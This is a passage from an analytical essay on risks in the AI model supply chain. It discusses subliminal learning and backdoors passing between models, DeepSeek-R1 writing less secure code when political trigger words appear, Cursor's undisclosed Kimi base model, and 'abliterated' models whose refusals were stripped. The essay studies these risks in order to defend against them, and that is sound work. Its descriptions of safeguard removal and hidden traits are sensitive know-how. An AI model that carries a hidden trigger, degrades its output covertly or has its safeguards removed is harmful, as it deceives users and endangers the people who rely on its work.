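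They ran their main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through a fine-tuning service that no longer exists. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) nevertheless reproduced the effect on open-weight models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. For each trait, they fine-tuned students on 10,000 filtered answers and repeated the training five times. In the most striking case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of its answers, against 0.06 per cent for the student without the trait, although both had trained only on numbers.

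The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. Some Qwen students, including those whose teachers favoured elephants or dogs, became less likely to name that animal. Sequences of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers. The researchers did not establish why Ministral was different. They also did not test harmful traits, so their results don't show how readily those would pass between open-weight models.

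In a smaller test, Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing. This is the most worrying result for anyone who filters data. LAION could search for abuse images by comparing files with a list, because the harm was in particular files. In these number sequences, no single item was suspicious, and the classifier could barely tell even the whole collection from ordinary numbers.

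*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which affects everything it writes, including numbers. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, can also pass between models in this way, according to a summary of earlier work in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

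Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Cloud and colleagues found it when the teacher and the student shared a base model, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes it as most consistent in that setting. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found it in pairs that differed in their starting parameters, training data, size or architecture. Those experiments used models without chat training, so the result may not apply to finished assistants. The same study observed the effect without LoRA, which contradicts the central claim of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). For now, a fine-tuner who chooses a teacher from another model family probably reduces the risk but does not remove it.

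### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

A trait can be hard to find even without such an indirect route. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, and developers soon used it to write software. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words in the instructions affected the quality of R1's code. It ran the original weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not influence the results.

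CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test that combined 50 programming tasks with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the client, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Repeating each combination five times gave 30,250 prompts per model. Without the descriptions, 19 per cent of R1's programs contained security flaws. The share rose to 27.2 per cent when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. When the prompt mentioned Falun Gong, R1 refused to write any code in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning the program in detail.

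CrowdStrike calls the Tibet result an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, or about 43 per cent of the original rate. The result is also one of the highest from a large number of combinations, some of which would be high by chance, although CrowdStrike says several of the effects were statistically significant. Another language model rated the code, and its ratings matched a human reviewer's on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 programs. Random errors in the ratings would tend to hide a difference rather than create one, but CrowdStrike does not report whether the model made more errors on the politically sensitive cases.

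CrowdStrike's most relevant result for a fine-tuner is that a smaller model trained on R1's answers showed much the same bias as R1, often more strongly. DeepSeek had made this model from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A developer who chose it for its Llama base would therefore have acquired a bias that apparently came from R1. CrowdStrike did not examine the training data, and R1's answers may have contained visible signs of the bias, so this is not necessarily subliminal learning.

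CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write bad code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have led it to link certain names with negative behaviour in general. The company acknowledges that this is a guess.

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with the same words. The nearest later test, *SecDrift* (2026), varied the industry named in the prompt and found that the choice of model affected security more consistently than the industry did. This neither confirms nor refutes CrowdStrike's result, because the industries were not politically sensitive and R1 produced code for only 43 per cent of the prompts. The finding therefore rests on one company's experiment, and although it was large, others should repeat it.

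### Who should retest, and who can afford to

Applying a base model's safety record to a fine-tuned version is an example of what Leveson calls asynchronous evolution, because the record was not updated when the model changed. In STPA terms, the fine-tuner's process model (its understanding of the system it controls) still describes the old parameters. The mistake is understandable, since the fine-tuned model often keeps "Instruct" in its name and performs well at the new task. Releasing it without a new safety test is an unsafe control action if fine-tuning has weakened its refusals.

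The fine-tuner is in the best position to notice that safeguards have been lost. It has both the original and the fine-tuned model, knows what it changed and can ask both models the same questions. Qi and colleagues' test had 330 questions, and anyone with the equipment to fine-tune a model can run that many through both versions. Judging the answers takes more care, given how often Han and Takahashi's judges disagreed. But a lone developer could read a few hundred answers in a day or two, and a rise in harmful responses from 6 to 75 per cent would be obvious long before the end.

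Repairs can also require little data. Guo and colleagues brought harmful responses back to zero with ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. A fine-tuner can also include safety examples in the new data from the start. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, making safety examples 3 per cent of the data reduced harmful responses from 29.7 to 2.7 per cent for the summarising model, but only from 32.3 to 21.7 per cent for the one trained on Alpaca. That difference is a reason to test again after a repair.

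However, Gan and colleagues point out that many practitioners lack the computing power for methods that work during fine-tuning. One alternative is to let a second, safer model influence each word as the specialised model writes. In one of their tests, this reduced a mathematics model's accuracy from 79.0 to 27.7 per cent, mostly because the second model kept it writing after it had reached the right answer. Their own method adjusts the model's internal activity instead and avoids that fault. A company that buys or downloads such a repair still has to check that the product works.

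Four small models alone had 2,688 derivatives, so trainers cannot be expected to test every one. They could make testing much easier for fine-tuners by publishing a short set of test questions and their own model's results. They could also publish some refusal examples for fine-tuners to mix into their training data. To meet Hsiung and colleagues' concern about attackers, trainers could write these examples separately and keep the original safety data private. For the gravest dangers, trainers can also rely less on refusals and more on filtering the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing a whole field of dangerous knowledge seems to withstand later fine-tuning better than filtering aimed at simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

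The deployer should test too, because it knows who will use the product and can still decide not to release it. The maker of the study aid can ask the questions that teenagers ask, which the trainer's tests and general benchmarks may leave out. CrowdStrike gives companies similar advice about coding assistants. But the deployer's test comes last, and if the model fails, the deployer may have neither the original training data nor the skill to find out why.

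Information about lost refusals is easy to obtain, and both the fine-tuner and the deployer can act on it, but often neither has a duty to do so. A hobbyist who uploads a model has usually promised nothing to the people who download it, and a company that downloads it may assume that somebody has already run the safety tests. A hosting platform could help by asking every fine-tuner to state whether they have repeated the base model's safety tests, and by displaying "not tested" where they have not.

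Retesting is much less effective against hidden traits. CrowdStrike found the bias in R1 because it had an idea of which words to try, and a fine-tuner with no such suspicion could run thousands of tests without including Tibet. Casper and colleagues warn that a long chain of modifications gives any single contributor more opportunity to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to establish who is accountable. A fine-tuner can at least record which base model it used, which models wrote its training data and what instructions they had. If someone later discovers a fault in one of those models, the people downstream will know to look for it in theirs.

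## A product with an undisclosed base model: Cursor's Composer 2

When Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI coding tool, launched its model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, it did not name a base model. By the next day it had confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nobody reported any resulting harm, so in STPA terms the case involves a hazard but no known loss. The hazard is that a flaw in K2.5 could persist in Composer 2, and people who rely on Composer 2 would have no reason to look for it if they didn't know the base model.

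### An identifier in the traffic

Composer 2 writes and edits software inside Cursor's editor, where it can also run commands and search the web. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, credited the model's improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run", meaning further training of an existing model on a large amount of text, in this case mostly code. An attentive reader could therefore have worked out that Composer 2 had a base model, but not which one.

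A developer who goes by Fynn identified the base model within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a program that displayed each request, and saw the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part refers to Kimi K2.5 and "rl" to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), an unsigned analysis, suggests that the numbers are a date and a training step. Cursor's engineers had recorded the model's origin in its name, but the company had not told customers. Fynn's advice was "At least rename the model ID", which would have removed the clue. Cursor soon blocked this way of inspecting its traffic, as it had already done for the previous model.

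Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi. He said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes the co-founder Aman Sanger as saying, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

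The omission may have been an oversight, but Cursor had avoided the same question before. When the first Composer came out in October 2025, the software developer Willison (2025) noted in *Composer* that Cursor had not said whether it built the model on someone else's. Asked directly, the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied that the company was focused on reinforcement learning. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor stayed silent about Kimi because its $29.3 billion valuation depended on its reputation as a research company, and because some customers are wary of Chinese models. This is plausible, but VentureBeat offers no direct evidence for it.

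Cursor has since been more open about the base model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush names K2.5 and thanks the team behind it. But in April 2026 the launch post still did not name Kimi, though it mentioned the technical report.

### What a quarter of the compute leaves open

Robinson's figure measures how much work went into each stage of training, not how much of K2.5's behaviour remains, so customers cannot infer from it that Composer 2 has only a quarter of its base model's faults.

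The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that Cursor adjusted all of K2.5's parameters, about a trillion, and raised the model's score on the company's own coding test from 36.0 to 61.3. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on a public test of bug fixing in several programming languages. K2.5 scored 65.1 on that test when Cursor ran it but 73.0 according to Moonshot, so the improvement may have been very small. A flaw in K2.5 could have survived, disappeared or changed outside the tasks that Cursor trained for.

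Cursor chose K2.5 over two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It compared the three models on how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. K2.5 did best on knowledge, and DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the other two. Cursor also considered how efficiently each model ran on its systems. After training Composer 2, Cursor tested whether it followed instructions, wrote good code, coped with interruptions and refrained from editing files when a user had only asked a question.

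The technical report gives no results for refusals or other safety tests, for either the candidates or the finished model. Cursor may have run such tests without publishing them. But customers needed to know what the base was to compare its safeguards with Composer 2's. They would also have known which outside research was relevant. For example, CrowdStrike's finding about politically sensitive words in DeepSeek-R1 might have led some of them to try the same words on Composer 2, which also has a Chinese base, although there is no evidence that K2.5 shares R1's bias.

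### The partnership and the licence

Moonshot responded on 20 March by congratulating Cursor and saying it was proud that K2.5 had provided the foundation for Composer 2. It said Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Fireworks, an inference provider, was involved before the launch. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 attempted coding tasks on machines run by Fireworks, and Cursor used the results to adjust the model's parameters. After each step Cursor sent the changes to Fireworks, which therefore held every new version of the model.

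According to the unsigned analysis, some Moonshot employees publicly objected that Cursor had no permission, but later deleted their posts. If that account is right, Moonshot had the information but it had not reached everyone there who needed it, much as the odd roll readings did not reach the right engineers before the Milstar launch.

The licence may also have required Cursor to name the base model. Moonshot AI allows commercial use of its Kimi K2 models, but its *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for an earlier model in the series, adds a condition. If a product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its maker must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2" in the interface. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, a user quoted the same clause with the name "Kimi K2.5" and asked why Cursor had not followed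 it.

The unsigned analysis cites an estimate of about $2 billion for Cursor's annual revenue, or roughly $167 million a month, which is about eight times the threshold. The analysis found no mention of Kimi in Cursor's interface. Moonshot could have waived the condition in a separate contract, so this does not establish a breach. Moonshot's statement suggests some agreement existed, but neither company has published the terms.

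Moonshot presumably wrote the clause to get credit for its work. Users can also learn from the credit which model they are relying on, but the clause applies only to very large products. A small company could offer a modified K2.5 to hundreds of clinics without naming the original model. The licence also requires anyone who passes on copies of the model to include Moonshot's copyright notice, but people who use a model over the internet never receive a copy.

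Moonshot later set stricter terms for a newer model, Kimi K3. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that companies selling access to models need a separate agreement before they use Kimi K3 commercially if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Such agreements would at least give Moonshot a list of its largest distributors, which it could use to warn them about a fault and which EleutherAI lacked for GPT-J.

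### Who hears about a flaw

Moonshot AI made two corrections to K2.5 on 29 January 2026. According to the changelog in its model card, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it removed a default instruction that could cause unexpected behaviour and replaced an incorrect marker in the template that formats conversations for the model. Developers who knew they were using K2.5 could find these corrections by returning to the model card. Those who relied on someone else's copy would see only the changes made before it was copied, unless its owner kept it up to date.

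Suppose a researcher discovers a more serious flaw in K2.5. When the model writes login pages with a certain popular toolkit, it often leaves out a password check. The flaw has survived Cursor's training, and a payroll company has been using Composer 2 to write its software since the launch. The researcher tells Moonshot, which publishes a warning. The table compares how the warning would spread if Cursor had named the base model with how it would spread if the base had remained secret.

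| Party | If Cursor has named the base | If the base is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Can test Composer 2 as well and warn Cursor directly | Has no particular reason to contact Cursor |
| Moonshot | Knows that Composer 2 may have the flaw | Knows only if Cursor or Fireworks has told it about the product |
| Fireworks | Can connect the warning with Composer 2, which it helped to train | The same |
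| Cursor | Can connect the warning with its own product | The same |
| Payroll company | Can recognise the warning, stop using the model and check its existing code | Finds out only if Cursor, or someone else who knows the base, tells it |
| Employees whose pay data is at risk | Depend on the payroll company to protect them | The same, but the payroll company may not know there is a problem |

Naming the base model lets people outside Cursor find out that a warning about it may affect Composer 2, without waiting for Cursor to tell them. Cursor already knows which base it used, but it might miss the warning, take weeks to investigate or prefer to fix the model quietly.

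Cursor also could not fix the problem fully without telling its customers. It could retrain Composer 2 or add a filter, but the faulty login pages would already be in the payroll company's software, which Cursor has no authority to change. Only the payroll company can search that code and repair it. By not telling its customers, Cursor would omit a necessary control action, which is the first of the four types of unsafe control action in STPA.

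Disclosure might also lead thousands of customers to search their code needlessly if Cursor's training had removed the flaw. Cursor could prevent much of this by testing Composer 2 for the flaw and publishing the result alongside Moonshot's warning, which would take far less work than having every customer run the same test.

Product names can change before a flaw is traced. Composer 2.5 has the same base as Composer 2, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and Cursor has not disclosed the data it added. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor in April 2026 and had renamed the product Grok Build by December. Anyone tracing a flaw in code written the previous spring would need a record that connects these names.

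Cursor knew which base model it had used and could have told its customers, but it is less clear whether it had a duty to do so. The licence may have required Cursor to name the base model, unless the partnership provided otherwise, and EU law may impose separate duties if Cursor counts as the provider of a new model. The voluntary *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) advises each organisation to take on the risk-management tasks for which it has sufficient information and capability, or substantially more than others in the chain. By that standard, Cursor should have told its customers about the base model, since it knew the most about how Composer 2 was made and could reach all of them.

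### Family trees with missing branches

Researchers can study model lineage on a large scale because Hugging Face lets fine-tuners state which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the platform and linked derivatives to their bases to build family trees. It then compared the models' descriptions, much as a biologist compares inherited traits.

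Models in the same family resembled one another, but two derivatives of the same base tended to be more alike than either was to the base, evidently because fine-tuners were independently making similar changes. Model cards became shorter with each generation and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. The people furthest from the original trainer therefore tended to get the least specific information, although their models had changed the most.

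Laufer and colleagues also found that derivatives drifted from restrictive commercial licences towards more permissive ones, often in violation of the original terms. They had expected derivatives to keep or tighten their base model's terms. If a trainer forbids certain dangerous uses and a fine-tuner republishes the model without that condition, the next developer may never learn that it existed.

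*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) traced licences further downstream, into applications, using 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. When a model passed into an application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions on the model in 35.5 per cent of cases. Some of these cases may be less serious than they look, because a developer may intend the licence to cover only the application's own code. But a reader who sees only that licence could still misunderstand the model's terms.

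Both studies depend on what developers chose to declare, and neither method would have revealed the origin of Composer 2. Cursor did not publish the model's weights on Hugging Face or its product's code on GitHub, so there was no declaration to examine. Records have gaps even for published models. Moonshot's model card describes K2.5 as the result of further training of another model, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry lists its base model as "undefined".

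### From model cards to bills of materials

A model card is the simplest way to pass on a model's lineage, since one line can name the base. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of model cards and of similar documents for whole systems as uneven, and notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Someone also has to read the card and notice when it changes, and the payroll company would probably not check the cards of every model behind every tool it uses.

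A bill of materials is better suited to that task. In software, it is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their versions and suppliers. Its value became obvious in December 2021, when security researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a small component that many programs use to record events. Many companies did not know which of their products contained Log4j. With a complete list for each product, they could have searched for it automatically.

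An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. Both main software formats support this, CycloneDX since 2023 and SPDX since 2024, so the lack of a common format is now a weak reason for not providing one. If Cursor had given its customers such a list, the payroll company's software could have automatically matched Moonshot's warning to Composer 2. The list would not have shown whether the flaw survived Cursor's training, but the company would have known to ask. Cursor's launch post and technical report do not include an AI bill of materials.

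### Signed files

A signature protects against a different danger, that someone replaces or alters a model's files in transit. The trainer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The recipient computes the hashes again and uses the trainer's public key to check the signature. The check fails if even one parameter has changed.

NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in March 2025, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a model-signing tool the following month. Fireworks could use a signature to check that it had received the genuine K2.5. Signatures would be of little use to the payroll company, which never receives the files. A valid signature is also not evidence that a model is safe, because a trainer can sign a flawed model.

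Fine-tuning changes the files, so the trainer's signature no longer matches them. The fine-tuner can sign the new version, but that signature only identifies who made it. To preserve the lineage, the fine-tuner would have to include a statement naming the original model and its hashes. Recipients would still have to trust that statement, since a dishonest fine-tuner could sign a false one.

### Reporting flaws and incidents

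All these records describe a model at the time of the handoff. People who discover a problem later need a way to tell everyone it affects. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI companies are far behind the software industry in handling such reports. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, and programmes that accept many kinds of report and protect researchers who follow agreed rules from legal action. They also want better ways to send each report to every organisation it may concern.

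That last proposal would help most in the example. A coordinator could send the report to Moonshot, Fireworks, Cursor and any other company with a derivative, so the researcher would not need to guess which products use K2.5. But the coordinator would need to know which companies have derivatives, so coordinated disclosure works much better if companies keep bills of materials and share at least the names of their base models.

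Incident reporting starts after something has gone wrong. If an intruder got into the payroll company's system through one of the faulty login pages, a good report would name Composer 2, its version and its base model, so that others could look for the same fault. A report without these details would help as little as Amazon's reports helped NCMEC.

Experts still regard such channels as something to build. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research to rank possible improvements. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Incident response plans adapted to AI supply chains ranked third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but their disclosure statement does not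 list either measure among the recommendations that could bring them business. The rankings are informed opinions, and the paper did not test how many harms better reporting would prevent.

### Cost, secrecy and unread documents

Companies have reasons to resist these measures, but some of the measures take far less work than others. A full inventory of training data could take months, especially for a fine-tuner whose base model came without one. Naming the base model takes one sentence, and Cursor's engineers had already put the information in the model's name. A sensible rule would require companies to disclose the base model and its version first, and leave the harder items for later.

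Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing training data and methods than to naming a base model. Cursor's technical report describes its training in detail, including the models the company rejected, so Cursor evidently decided that it could reveal this much and still compete. A firm that thinks naming its base model would hurt it commercially could give the name only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, or to a coordinator who would use it only to forward warnings. Barrett and colleagues recommend something similar for security vulnerabilities, which companies can leave out of public documents but share with auditors and information-sharing organisations. If only the coordinator knew the name, though, the payroll company would again depend on Cursor to pass on warnings.

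It is fair to object that nobody reads long model cards. Widder and Nafus also found that a person may lack the knowledge to interpret a good description. A bill of materials avoids part of this problem because a program can read it and alert someone when a listed component has a known flaw. That person still has to decide what to do, so the warning should include a test customers can run and instructions for finding the affected code.

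## From fine-tuner to hosting platform: models with safeguards deliberately removed

Third parties alter open-weight models so that the models rarely refuse requests, then publish the altered copies. Users call these copies "abliterated", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". A warning about a flawed model helps only users who want the flaw fixed, and some people download these copies because of the alteration. The makers usually advertise the change in the model's name, so it is visible to the hosting platform, which decides whether to distribute the file.

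### How many there are

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Abliterating a model used to take an expert, but new software has made it much easier. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, but that figure includes models with other labels, such as "uncensored", so it can't be used to measure growth since May. By either count, these models make up only about 0.2 per cent of the more than three million on the platform.

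Almost a year earlier, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reported a higher count, 8,608, because it used a broader search. It searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, then removed image generators, speech systems and other models that do not write text. One of the terms was "roleplay", which can also describe a storytelling model that still refuses harmful requests. It counted repositories, the pages that hold model files, so several compressed versions of one model can each add to the total. But the search would have missed altered models whose makers used none of the 18 terms.

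The study also tested a selection of these models with unsafe requests about election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. Unmodified models complied with 18.8 per cent of the requests, and the modified ones with 74.1 per cent on average. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. More than half of the 8,608 repositories used a file format designed for ordinary consumer computers, which means many users would not need an inference provider.

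The top 5 per cent of uploaders accounted for over 60 per cent of downloads, so distribution is more concentrated than the number of models suggests. A platform that wanted to reduce the supply could start with a few accounts. Download counts can overstate the number of users, since someone who rents a new machine each day may download the same model each time.

### What the terrorism pilot measured

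A model that complies with a dangerous request may still give a useless answer. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to keep terrorists from exploiting the internet, tried to measure both willingness and usefulness in a pilot test. Its director, Adam Hadley, describes the results in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and ran equivalent web searches for comparison. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find.

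Two of the 27 models were publicly available copies without safeguards, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Across the pilot, models complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42 per cent when the same requests claimed to be for research. Someone willing to lie about their purpose can therefore get some of these requests answered without an altered model.

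The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and the testers asked each question once, in text, without following up. Hadley therefore calls the figures lower bounds. This is reasonable for ordinary models, whose refusals a persistent user can often overcome, but rates of 89 and 100 per cent have little room to rise. Two models are also a small sample of several thousand. Hadley reports how often they complied but not how good their answers were, and he notes that removing refusals can make a model perform worse.

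There is even less evidence of actual harm. Michigan Public mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended software for removing safeguards. The hazard is well documented, but nobody can monitor models on private computers to find out how often it leads to harm.

### One takedown in October 2026

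Hugging Face's rules could apply to many of these models. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which tracks changes to the document, the company can remove content and suspend accounts. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse if their content could help someone generate child abuse material or terrorist propaganda. Someone who removes the refusals from a capable language model has arguably done the opposite. The clause on computer security is narrower. In ConductAtlas' copy, it covers content "designed to" damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them.

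In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The uploader had used the model's name to advertise it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which the uploader said refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A third version, from a different account, also remained, although it was described as built for offensive security and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

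The word "designed" may explain why Hugging Face left up the uploader's second model, whose name did not mention attacks. If so, an uploader can comply by giving much the same file a blander name. The wording does not explain why the third model stayed up, since its makers stated its purpose openly. Perhaps nobody had reported it. In STPA terms, Hugging Face provided a control action in one case and omitted it in another where the grounds seem equally strong.

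The takedown probably made little difference to what attackers could do, because the original GLM-5.3 was poorly protected too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from the rival developer Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of tests.

GitHub tells its users more clearly what it allows. *Active malware or exploits* permits security research that could also help attackers, but says GitHub may restrict such material in rare cases of very widespread abuse. *Synthetic media and AI tools* lists what reviewers consider, including how a project is configured and how its makers market it. If Hugging Face adopted GitHub's rule on exploits, it might well keep most of its altered language models, but uploaders and critics would know why.

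### Image models of real people

The case for removal is stronger when a derivative harms a particular person. Many derivatives of image generators are small LoRA files that adapt the generator to depict one real person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched for these files on Hugging Face and Civitai, a platform popular with people who make AI images.

On Civitai, the researchers found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Some depicted people who were not well known, including an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 derivatives of the popular Stable Diffusion and Flux model families on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. Civitai hosted almost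 1,900 of these models and Hugging Face about 200.

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so they inferred each model's purpose from its listing. A "Celebrity" tag does not establish that a model is for sexual images, and only 14.5 per cent of the models with that tag were also tagged "sexy". But uploaders had reason to be discreet, since Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Its rules applied mainly to the example pictures on a model's page, so an uploader could publish the model as long as those pictures weren't sexual. Hugging Face's written policy was stricter because it required the consent of anyone depicted, but Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any model card they examined.

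After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users moved them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an archive of deleted Civitai models whose pages linked to copies on Hugging Face. The ban thus increased the supply of these models on Hugging Face, even though its rules were stricter than Civitai's.

Journalists then found many of the models. When Transformer, a publication about AI, sent Hugging Face a list of links in July 2025, the company removed some of the models but left others, and it did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quotes a spokesperson who said that staff were always working to identify such content and invited people to report it. Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump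 cabinet official* reported that one user offered more than a dozen tools for making nude deepfakes of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the accounts from the 2025 investigation still existed, although some or all of their files were gone.

Hugging Face dealt with the files it was told about but left the people who uploaded them free to continue. LAION made a similar mistake when it deleted one suspicious entry from its dataset without reconsidering its filters. On Civitai, one user had published 975 of the "Celebrity" models, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning such users as well as deleting their models. They also suggest asking uploaders for evidence of consent before a model goes online.

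Checks at upload can work. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. This is some evidence that a determined platform can enforce a rule before journalists get involved, at least where the prohibited content is easy to define.

### Apps that run on the platform

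Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, small applications that let visitors use a model in a web browser without downloading it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, published in July 2026, examined image-editing Spaces and found evidence of output moderation in 3 per cent of them. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces to see what visitors would ask for. Of the requests, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. In 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests, that person was a minor.

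Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face two days after the findings appeared. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked the company what role the platform, the operator of a Space, the model's developer and any outside service provider each play in preventing misuse. An STPA analyst would ask the same question, because each of the four could assume that another had installed a filter.

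According to the letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but reportedly said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. That may be true for a million applications that do very different things, but the argument is weaker for image editors, a much smaller group that already has its own category on the site. Hugging Face could require their operators to install a filter before it lists them. A visitor to a Space could not switch that filter off, unlike someone who downloads a model that comes with one.

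A shortage of money may be part of the difficulty, and the sale of Hugging Face could change that. The company's annual revenue was running at about $100 million in June 2026, according to Transformer. In September NVIDIA agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The sale is still pending, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promises that the platform will continue to support open models from every builder. NVIDIA could keep that promise and still pay for more reviewers.

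### Research tools, censorship and mass distribution

Defenders of unrestricted language models can argue that safeguards sometimes block legitimate security work. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) recounts that after an AI system broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026, the company's staff tried and failed to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Forensic work involves large amounts of real attack material, which can easily trigger safeguards meant to block requests for help with an attack. Boudier advises companies to have an open model ready on their own machines. This is a good argument for open weights and for models that can distinguish investigation from attack, but it does not follow that every security team needs a model with no refusals at all.

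There are other legitimate uses. A researcher interviewed by NPR suggested that the police could use modified models to simulate terrorist attacks.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, calls them "censorship" and objects that a few large companies decide what a model may discuss. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power for good. One can share his worry about the companies without supporting the removal of safeguards. Trainers do sometimes block harmless questions, and users have little say in where the limits are. But a user who wants frank answers about drugs or politics does not need a model that will also help with ransomware.

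Not all critics want to ban private alteration. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that this differs from offering the finished models to everybody. His distinction suggests that platforms such as Hugging Face could decline to distribute altered models to the public, while a security company could still alter a model for its own staff or share it with people whose identity and purpose it had checked. Some legitimate users would lose access, particularly students and independent researchers without an institution to vouch for them.

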